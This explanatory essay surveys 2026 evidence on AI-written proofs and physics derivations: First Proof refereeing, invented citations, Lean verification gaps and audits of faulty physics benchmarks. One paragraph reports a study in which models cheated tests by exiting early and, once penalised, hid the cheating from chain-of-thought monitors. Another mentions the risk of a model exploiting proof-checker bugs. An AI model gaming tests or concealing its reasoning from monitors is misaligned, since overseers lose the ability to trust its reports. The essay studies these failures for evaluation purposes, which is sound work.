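In a proof, the derivation is the answer, so a correct final number can't make up for bad reasoning. Early results were poor. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded models' proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and the other models earned less than 5 per cent. *IneqMath* (2025) found a similar weakness on inequality problems, where OpenAI's o1 scored below 10 per cent when every step had to be sound, far lower than when only the final answer counted.

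In February 2026, a group of mathematicians began the First Proof project to test models on harder problems. The problems came from the mathematicians' own research, and they had not yet put their solutions online (*First Proof*, 2026), so models couldn't have memorised the answers. According to The Sociable, models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems in the first round, but only two held up under expert review. The organisers ran that round informally, and OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that people had chosen the best of several attempts for some of its entries.

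For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran four systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the verdicts on 39 submissions. At least two experts refereed each submission without knowing which system had written it. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Three of the systems were harnesses, software that calls a model many times and checks its work.

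| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

In all, 17 of the 39 submissions passed, or 44 per cent. Technical faults disrupted Momus's run and cost ProofCouncil one submission.

The rejected proofs failed in several ways:

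- **An invented theorem.** For a problem by Larry Guth about stretching four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from one of Guth's own papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement that the model had to prove. The argument from it was valid but circular.
- **A false lemma.** A lemma is an intermediate result used in a larger proof. On a probability problem, the UCLA system relied on a lemma to which the referees found a counterexample. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a similar lemma. Both systems attributed their lemmas to sources that don't appear to contain them.
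- **A real theorem stated too strongly.** To prove that a random process has only one stable distribution, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro needed a property to hold at every starting point. It cited a result that guarantees the property only at almost every point. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert could easily miss this error.
- **A real theorem outside its conditions.** Momus applied a theorem about Möbius bands, which form when someone joins the ends of a strip with a half twist. The theorem covers strips that bend without stretching, but the problem allowed changes in length.
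- **A gap at the hardest step.** On a problem about structures called matroids, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro explained the easy parts at length. At the crucial step it claimed that the result followed from standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works.

The referees repeatedly reported that last pattern. The models explained routine steps in detail but were vague about difficult ones, so the amount of detail could easily give a reader false confidence. Asking a model to check its own work may not help much, since the models in Zhang's invented worlds usually missed their own errors.

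Some submissions stated their limits openly. For example, ProofCouncil's rejected attempt at Guth's problem made clear that the main result remained unproved, and the referees found real progress in the first half of the attempt.

Correct proofs could still mislead readers about where the ideas came from. The Möbius band problem was a variation on one that the mathematician Richard Schwartz had already solved in print. Three systems solved the new version by adapting his proof, but two didn't cite his paper, and the third cited it only as background. ProofCouncil's proof followed parts of the paper line by line, including its geometric labels. Someone who read only that proof would have credited the system with Schwartz's ideas.

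### Better proofs, weak citations

The third round, in October 2026, had ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages, compared with eight pages before. According to First Proof (2026), at least one system solved each problem. The organisers also introduced negative marks for wrong proofs to give systems a reason not to answer when they didn't have a solution.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now based mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and Astra alone solved seven. MerLean, another harness using Astra, solved four. Anthropic's Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, based on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

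The problems differed from those in June, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is substantial. The justifications improved less than the answers. The referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They also gave negative marks to the writing in a third of ProofCouncil's solutions.

Old open problems are a less controlled test than First Proof's unpublished ones, because someone may have solved them without the list's keepers noticing. A public website tracks hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system based on Google's Gemini screened 700 that were listed as open. Experts assessed the results and classified 13 problems as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the system had found existing solutions to the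 other eight problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of new solutions at four. It also notes that another supposedly open Erdős problem had appeared in a 2012 Chinese contest.

A correct proof of such a problem therefore doesn't show that the model derived it. The solution may have been in the training text, or the model may have combined known techniques in a new way. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that it can be hard to tell which happened.

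They also warn that a success rate can't be calculated from announced successes, because companies seldom report their failures. OpenAI was more transparent in October 2026, when it released 372 results on open problems after posing about 4,000 to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that within days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Those 17 are under 5 per cent of the results released, far below the failure rate in First Proof's second round. But these were selected results, and 42 per cent came with computer-checked proofs, whereas First Proof graded everything its systems submitted.

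### Whether the account matters when the answer is right

Researchers disagree about how much a bad explanation matters if the result is correct. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it was more productive to talk about what models can do than to qualify their successes with claims about how they work. By then, OpenAI's models had solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. He cited the published chain of thought as evidence that the model reasons as a person would, but the published text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

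Kambhampati thinks that the intermediate text a reasoning model writes can mislead people about how the model works. He hypothesizes that the model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval". In his view, the text makes the right continuation more likely whether or not it forms an argument, much as mumbling to oneself can jog the memory. He doesn't deny that the models produce correct results. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, also doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful explanations.

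Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that how much an explanation matters depends on the use. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is useful because people can test its predictions, even though nobody can fully explain them. But Mitchell wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system to apply a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

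Much of this disagreement comes from treating a justification as both an argument for the answer and an account of how the model reached it. As an argument, a proof only has to be sound. Mathematicians often find a result by intuition and write a proof afterwards, and nobody rejects the proof because it doesn't describe how they found the result. If experts can check every step of a model's proof, it doesn't matter much whether the model followed those steps to reach its answer.

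A model's justification has to describe accurately how the model works, because people use it to predict what the model will do next. A solver who ignores a pendulum's angle when calculating its period will be right at 5 degrees and wrong at 90. An explanation could reveal this in advance only if it accurately describes the solver's method. In many fields, people also have no quick way to check the result, so they rely more on the explanation.

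A model's written reasoning can expose some bad behaviour even when it is incomplete. In a 2025 OpenAI study summarised by 科学なるほど新聞, models cheated on tests by exiting early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the models' actions caught 60 per cent of these cases, while one that also read their chains of thought caught 95 per cent. When researchers penalised another model for thoughts about cheating, it continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it.

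Outside researchers can't easily examine how faithful the strongest models' stated reasoning is. OpenAI has kept the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models private since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy.

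## Checking a derivation with outside tools

People who can't see how a model reached its answer can still check the derivation it wrote. The table lists six ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column applies each check to the pendulum released from 90 degrees, for which the solver used the small-swing law and answered 2.006 seconds instead of 2.368.

| Check | What it takes in | What it verifies | What it misses | The answer of 2.006 s |
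|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | The formula | Both sides have the same units | Wrong numerical factors | Passes |
| Limiting cases | The formula and a case with a known answer | The two agree in that case | Errors in other cases | Passes for small swings, fails near 180 degrees |
| Computer algebra | Equations | The symbolic steps | An equation that doesn't fit the situation | Passes |
| Simulation | The equation of motion and the starting position | The number for one case | A wrong equation | Fails |
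| Second model | The whole problem and solution | Nothing for certain | Errors that both models make | Depends on the model |
| Proof assistant | A formal statement and its proof | The conclusion follows from the premises | False or unintended premises | Depends on the premises |

### Units and limiting cases

A length divided by an acceleration has the units m/(m/s²) = s², so √(L/g) is a time, as a period should be. A solver who wrote √(g/L) would get 1/s and know it was wrong. But angles in radians have no units, so the formula would still pass if it were multiplied by any function of the release angle. The factor of two that many models lost in the cyclone problem has no units either, so checking units can't reveal that it's missing.

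The textbook law also passes the check for very small swings, but it fails at the opposite limit. A weight that starts at exactly 180 degrees, straight above the pivot, would balance there forever, so the period must grow without bound as the release angle approaches 180 degrees. The exact formula gives a 1 m pendulum a period of 4.89 seconds from 170 degrees, 7.83 from 179 and 10.77 from 179.9, while the textbook law gives 2.006 seconds for all three. However, a solver who thinks the angle doesn't matter has little reason to try this limit.

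A wrong formula can pass checks in both limits. Dividing the textbook pendulum period by √cos(θ₀/2) gives a formula that has the right units, agrees with the textbook law for small swings and grows without bound as θ₀ approaches 180 degrees. At 90 degrees it gives 2.386 seconds, about 0.75 per cent too long.

### Computer algebra and simulation

A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica, manipulates formulas by fixed rules. It can differentiate θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t) twice and confirm that this motion satisfies

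d²θ/dt² + (g/L) θ = 0.

The motion repeats every 2π√(L/g), so the solver's algebra is right. The mistake was using the small-angle equation at 90 degrees, which the program would reveal only if someone entered the original equation with sin θ. The left-hand side would then be −5.6 at release instead of 0.

Computer algebra can also lose conditions. Most systems simplify x/x to 1 without recording that x can't be 0. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) notes that when a model derives a result in Mathematica, it may be hard to track down the assumptions and the range in which the result holds.

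A numerical simulation follows the motion in small steps. It starts with the weight at rest at 90 degrees and calculates the angular acceleration, −(g/L) sin θ, which is initially −9.81 radians per second squared. It uses this to calculate the speed and angle a thousandth of a second later, then repeats the process. The weight reaches the bottom after about 0.592 seconds, a quarter of the exact period. The textbook law predicts 0.502 seconds, so the error is obvious.

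If the same program used θ in place of sin θ, it would confirm the wrong answer. A simulation also covers only one release angle at a time, and small errors in it can sometimes change the result a lot. Near the top, moving the release point from 179 to 179.9 degrees lengthens the period by almost 3 seconds. Similarly, Krippendorf and colleagues note that even when a neural network's solution to a differential equation is guaranteed to nearly satisfy the equation, bounding the solution's error takes further assumptions.

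### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read the problem as well as the solution, so it can check whether the solution uses the right law. It may detect that 90 degrees is too large an angle for the small-swing law. But it may also have learned that law from the same textbooks and accept the answer for the same reason the first model gave it. Krippendorf and colleagues accept that AI reviewers help, but point out that people then have to trust the reviewer instead.

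Reviewers can also reject correct work. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks written proofs using Lean, a proof assistant. Experts compared its verdicts with their own on 137 proofs. The system rarely passed a faulty proof, but it marked 11 of the 56 fully correct ones as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

A specific objection can also be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) looked at cases where reviewers had rejected a translation of a mathematical statement into Lean. Nine rejections gave a wrong reason, and Lean could prove four of those reasons false.

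### What a proof assistant guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This usually takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use a proof assistant such as Lean. *Construction-Verification* (2026) distinguishes computer algebra systems, which calculate, from Lean, which verifies that a derivation follows from the axioms.

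Lean treats a statement as a type, like "real number" in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. An object of the type "0 < m" is a proof that m is positive. A small program called the kernel checks that every object has its stated type. The kernel checks the finished object, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model found the proof, or how.

In a short physics example, Krippendorf and colleagues use Lean to define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, so nobody can create a particle without that proof. They then prove that its kinetic energy, ½mv², is never negative. The result is certain to hold for anything that fits the definition. But the definition covers only slow particles moving in one dimension, and Lean can't check whether it is the right description of a particular system.

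For the pendulum, the result depends on what the solver writes down as the starting point:

- If the premise is that every simple pendulum has the period 2π√(L/g), Lean accepts the answer of 2.006 seconds, because it doesn't test whether the premise is true.
- If the premises are the equation with sin θ and a release from rest at 90 degrees, 2.006 seconds doesn't follow, so the solver can't complete the proof.
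- If the law is a theorem that holds to within 0.1 per cent for angles up to 7 degrees, the solver has to prove that 90 is at most 7 before using it.

The last version forces the solver to check the applicability condition, which models often fail to do, but only if someone has included the condition in the theorem.

### When the formal version doesn't match

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) emphasises that the kernel checks the proof of a statement but not whether the statement is the one people meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A direct translation into Lean can easily leave out "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is then a solution and the translated statement is false.

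People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof succeeds. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that its AI system sometimes produced valid proofs of weaker or more specialised statements than the intended ones. The project relied on human reviewers to catch these. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems.

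Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with a true theorem, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. They asked the model to write the same argument in Lean. It returned a proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the original proof was correct.

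Bastounis and colleagues explain that in this kind of translation, the model keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. The process never compares the Lean proof with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for grading written proofs, therefore counts a Lean result as strong evidence only if it concerns the right step and the translation is faithful.

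Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, have solutions that break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper, about undoing a derivative, bounds the result and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5.

Both versions split the function into waves with frequencies k and add up a bound for each wave. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave's size by up to |k|ᵐ, and undoing the derivative can cost another factor of |k|. Knowing that the original function has r bounded derivatives divides the size by |k|ʳ. The bound for each wave is therefore proportional to

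|k|^(m + 1 − r),

which is |k|⁻³ for the paper's r = m + 4 and |k|⁻⁴ for the Lean code's r = m + 5. In two dimensions both sums are finite, so the paper's version seems to work too, but Lean has checked only the weaker one. Another bound, on the effect of pressure, differs in both its formula and its proof.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem itself. Their few examples don't show how common such mismatches are. A second model can help find them. GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes, but the researchers had made it much easier to find by naming the lemma and saying they suspected a mistranslation.

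The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve for every program. So no program can translate every possible text faithfully, though one might still work for most ordinary papers.

### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for people to check by reading. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, and nothing caught the errors, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million.

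A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The communities established four things:

1. **The statement is right.** The proof uses the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof file.
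3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported file.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the full export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

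Using several checkers protects against bugs in any one of them. Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen a model try this without being asked, but he wrote a checker called con-leche to remove the risk, with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

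Readers therefore don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, but they do have to trust the statement being proved, which takes only two lines using Mathlib's definitions. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

Other statements are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding what it proves requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that in mid-November its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

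### Formal checking in physics

Formal physics is less developed than formal mathematics. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced Lean4PHYS, which combines a library of units and physical laws with 200 statements from university textbooks and competitions. Given 16 attempts at each statement, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 39.5 per cent of them with the library and 7.5 per cent without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o all failed to prove any of the 34 hardest. Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

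In one problem, an object's position after t seconds is 3t² − 2t metres, and the model has to prove that the object's acceleration is 6 m/s² and its initial velocity is −2 m/s. The formal statement includes the law x = ½at² + v₀t as a premise. The model can compare the two expressions to get ½a = 3 and v₀ = −2, but it never has to decide whether the law applies, because the people who wrote the statement had already decided that.

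Later projects have covered more of physics. For *FormalScience* (2026), one expert working with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced 200 physics statements with complete formal proofs in a month, for about $50. *AxQM* (2026) turned exercises from a standard quantum computing textbook into a benchmark that covers only finite-dimensional systems. Krippendorf and colleagues report that researchers have also formalised the construction of a simple quantum field.

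Formal checking has also found an error in published physics. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, examined a widely cited 2006 paper on an extension of the standard theory of particle physics. The theory is stable only if its potential energy has a lower limit. For fields of overall size K in a given direction, the energy is

V = K·J₂ + K²·J₄,

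where J₂ and J₄ depend on the direction. If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest value of V is −J₂²/(4J₄). A stable theory needs a single limit that works for every direction, and this value can fall without bound if J₄ approaches zero too quickly.

The 2006 paper gave a condition that was supposed to guarantee stability. Tooby-Smith found a potential that meets the condition but has no lower limit, and verified the counterexample in Lean. He expects little effect on later work, because the error concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable. He chose the paper partly because he thought it was probably correct. He suggests there may be many such errors in physics, but a single case can't show how many.

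Lean could find this error because the problem was already mathematical. Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system. A proof assistant can check only the first. For the pendulum, someone has to decide whether the rod is light and rigid enough, and the friction small enough, to use the equation with sin θ. The evidence for these physical claims comes from measurements like those of Lima and Arun.

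Models are also better at proving statements than at choosing definitions. Lean checks a proof immediately, but it can't check whether a definition fits the physics. Krippendorf and colleagues warn about theorems that are named like physical laws but whose proofs only repeat a definition. For example, someone could define a pendulum's period as 2π√(L/g) and then prove the textbook law in one line for every release angle, even though the formula is accurate only for small angles.

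Physicists can guard against this by proving that a definition has the expected symmetries and gives the right results in known special cases and limits. The one-line definition would fail such a test near 180 degrees, where the period should grow without bound.

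## How much of the measured gap is error in the tests

Low scores on physics tests have been some of the main evidence that models are bad at derivations. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32 per cent on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better. Yet Astra missed only one of TheoPhysEval's 50 research problems when it could search the web. Sous and other physicists checked CritPt and five other tests and found that faulty questions, wrong answer keys and bad grading explained most of the apparent failures, though CritPt might also be much harder than TheoPhysEval.

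### Comparing final answers

The simplest way to grade a derivation is to compare its last line with a reference answer. This is easy for a number, but a formula can take many equivalent forms. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 500 problems, from high-school to olympiad level, each with a single formula as the answer. A computer algebra program simplifies the model's formula and the reference and checks whether they are equal. A failure shows that the last line is wrong but not which step went wrong.

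To give partial credit, Qiu and colleagues also use an edit distance. The program turns each formula into a tree whose nodes are numbers, variables and operations. It counts the fewest nodes it has to add, delete or change to turn the reference into the model's answer, with a discount for whole branches of more than five nodes. Dividing by the number of nodes in the reference gives r, and the score is

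100 if r = 0,

60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6,

0 if r is larger.

In one problem, three balls of mass m hang in a line on strings of length l, and a hammer gives the top ball a sideways speed v. The tension in the middle string is 2mg + 4mv²/l. An answer of 2mg + 2mv²/l scores 46.7. The reference answer, written as 2m(gl + 2v²)/l, has 15 nodes. Deleting two of them, the inner 2 and its multiplication, gives the wrong answer, so r = 2/15 and the score is 60 − 13.3.

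A solver could reach that wrong answer in at least two ways. Just after the blow, the top ball accelerates upwards at v²/l because it has started to move in a circle. The middle ball accelerates upwards at v²/l relative to the top one, so the two lower balls both accelerate at 2v²/l. A solver who forgets that the top ball is accelerating gets half of this. Another solver might understand the motion but drop a factor of 2 in the algebra. Both score 47 because the score measures how different the formula looks, so it can't distinguish a physics mistake from an algebra slip.

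Qiu and colleagues calculate that 500 problems graded with partial credit distinguish models about as well as 1,500 graded right or wrong. Partial credit reduces the random error in the scores, but it doesn't help if the grading program consistently rejects correct answers.

A language model can also act as the judge. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-written questions, the judge checks whether the response's final answer agrees with the reference. A model judge usually handles unfamiliar notation better, though it can also make mistakes. A judge that compares only final answers can't locate the faulty step either.

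### Grading the steps

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-PHYSICS*, tried to grade the derivation itself. They turned worked solutions from a book of PhD qualifying questions into graphs of formulas, with arrows from each formula to those that depend on it. A program then searches the model's solution for the same formulas. To compare two equations, it gives random values to all but one variable, solves both equations for the remaining variable, and repeats this at least ten times.

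If M is the set of reference formulas that the program finds, A the set of earlier formulas they depend on, and F the set of all formulas in the graph, the score is

S = |M ∪ A| / |F|.

One problem concerns a diver who drops 10 m into water and slows down under a drag force bv². A simplified graph might have five formulas:

1. V₀ = 14 m/s, the speed on impact
2. m dv/dt = −bv², the equation of motion
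3. V = V₀e^(−bx/m), the speed at depth x, which depends on formula 2
4. x = 5.76 m, the depth at which the speed has fallen to a tenth, which depends on formula 3
5. x = (m/b) ln(1 + bV₀t/m), the depth at time t, which also depends on formula 3

A solution with only the first two formulas scores 40 per cent, and the missing third formula suggests that the solver set up the physics correctly but couldn't integrate the equation. That is much more information than a wrong final answer gives. But a solution with only formula 4 scores 60 per cent, because formulas 2 and 3 get credit automatically. It would score the same if the solver had written a wrong equation of motion and remembered 5.76 m. The method can help locate the error in a wrong solution, but it can't detect an invalid derivation when the answer is right.

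Zhao and colleagues compared their scores with those of human experts on 70 solutions, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The graph method reached 0.35 and a model acting as judge reached 0.29. Neither shows strong agreement, and the judge was at a disadvantage because it could only mark a solution right or wrong. The program also failed to match some formulas that were equivalent only in the context of the problem, and it misread some notation for integrals and vectors.

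### The Yale audit

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a paper by a team mostly from Yale, first collected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 502 questions from four tests: HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, which covers undergraduate physics. The tests' own graders accepted 252 answers and rejected 250. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one in the other two.

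Physics PhD students then reviewed the rejected answers and gave each one of three labels:

- **Model error:** the question and the reference are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question, the reference and the model's answer are all correct, but the grader rejected the answer.
- **Benchmark error:** the question or the reference is faulty.

For the other two tests, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark (which covers condensed matter theory), experts reviewed every question they took on, whether or not the model had failed it. They had no record of the original verdict on each question, so they couldn't count grader errors.

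| Test | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

In the first four tests, 12 of the 250 rejected answers (4.8 per cent) were genuine model errors. Across all six tests, 19 of 308 were (6.2 per cent). The first figure is easier to interpret because the 51 benchmark errors in the last two tests may include questions that the model answered well.

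The grading method made a large difference to how often tests wrongly rejected answers. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which compare formulas by program, wrongly rejected 88 of the 130 answers that reviewers checked. HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, which use a model as judge at least in part, wrongly rejected 7 of 120. These figures don't show how often either method accepts a wrong answer.

### The tension in a rope

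One of PHYBench's grader errors concerns three identical balls of weight P that touch each other on a smooth table. A rope ties them together at the height of their centres, and a fourth identical ball rests on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from each lower centre to the top one makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3). If each lower ball pushes on the top one with force N, the vertical parts have to support its weight:

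3N√(2/3) = P, so N = P/√6.

The top ball pushes back on each lower ball, and the horizontal part of that push, N/√3 = P/(3√2), drives the lower ball outwards. The rope pulls it inwards along two sides of a triangle with a total force of 2T cos 30° = √3 T. Balancing the two forces gives

T = P/(3√6).

This was GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. The reference answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

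P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18.

In one PHYBench problem, the model's answer and the reference answer are both about 0.136P, but the grader gave the model no marks. The most likely explanation is a formatting problem, because PHYBench's program is supposed to recognise equal formulas but gives zero when it can't read one. In the diving problem from PRISM-Physics, the model's answers to all four parts agreed with the reference, and the program rejected them too.

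### Faulty questions and answer keys

Some questions lack information that the solver needs. In one PRISM-Physics question, the solver must find how long an electron took to reach a detector but is given no distances or times. In a CritPt question, the solver must find the energy of a system of spins without being told whether the formula uses Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term in the formula multiplies two of these matrices or operators, so the two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four.

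Other questions have wrong answer keys. In an HLE question about the apparent angles between stars, the solver has to find the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The key gives −√2, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The reference solution has the right algebraic expression but an arithmetic mistake in the last line. The correct value is 2 − √2, which was the model's answer.

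The full sample question that Zhao and colleagues print in their paper also has a faulty reference. It gives an electric field that points away from the origin with strength E = Ae^(−br)/r, and asks for the charge density. Gauss's law gives

ρ = (ε₀/r²) d(r²E)/dr = ε₀Ae^(−br)(1/r² − b/r).

The reference solution correctly works out the derivative but then states a different result:

ρ = −ε₀Abe^(−br)/r² + 4πε₀Aδ(r),

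where the last term is a point charge at the origin. This is the density for a field with r² in the denominator. The units given for A, volt-metres, also fit r² and not r, so an exponent probably went missing from the question. A solver who correctly answers the question as printed would disagree with the key.

The second part asks for the total charge, which is zero for either field. The other 23 formulas in the graph all lead to that result, so a solution containing only Q = 0 would earn full marks for its steps, including credit for the wrong density. The formatting instructions also reveal this answer.

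Errors like these may be much rarer in multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Reviewers found faults in 86 of 202 HLE-Physics questions, 30 of 50 in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 in CritPt. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a check of 5,406 questions that found wrong keys in 1.2 per cent. The check could have missed wrong keys that nobody disputed, but the difference is large. If derivation tests have more wrong keys than recall tests, comparing a model's scores on the two will exaggerate the gap between its ability to recall and its ability to derive.

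Complex tasks are hard to check in other fields too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in a popular coding test are broken. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that even for TheoPhysEval, several of the physicists who wrote the problems found small errors in their own solutions after GPT-6 Astra's output contradicted them.

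### What the corrected scores show

The Yale team then repaired or removed the faulty questions, tested GPT-5.6 Sol again and had a model judge the answers. Each score is an average over four attempts per question (mean@4), except the first CritPt score, which an outside testing firm averaged over five (mean@5).

| Test | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
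| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

The scores before and after the correction cover different questions, which matters most for HLE-Physics. A score of 47.3 per cent on 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, which would be 82 per cent of the 116 remaining questions, so removing the faulty questions is enough to explain the whole increase. Removing them is reasonable, but the reviewers looked for faults only in questions the model had failed. Faulty questions stayed in the test if the model's answer happened to match the key, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

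The result for CMT-Benchmark is more convincing. Experts repaired 29 questions and removed only one, and the same kind of judge graded the answers before and after. The score still rose by 26 points. However, the repairs involved judgement. An added condition can make a question easier as well as clearer, although the team tried to avoid this.

Most of the rise in the CritPt score must come from differences in how the two groups ran and graded the test, rather than from the repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 challenges that experts reviewed, before they repaired any of them. Even if it had failed all 14 of the others, it would have scored 66 per cent on the full set, twice the published score. The Yale team couldn't see the official solutions and used ones its experts had derived, so it can't say whether the official grader or the official answers were at fault. Anthropic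 separately had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4 per cent.

The counts also depend on uncertain labels. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 22 of these disagreements, one student had blamed the model. If all 22 had been ruled model errors, there would be at most 34 such errors, or 14 per cent of the rejected answers. The students also saw a preliminary review written by AI, which may have influenced them. A faulty question counted as a benchmark error even if the model reasoned badly about it.

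The 4.8 per cent figure is also not the model's failure rate. On the corrected HLE-Physics questions, 21 per cent of the model's individual attempts were wrong, but it failed only 9 per cent of the questions on all four attempts. An audit of questions that the model failed five times in a row therefore misses most of the occasional errors that a user who asks once would see.

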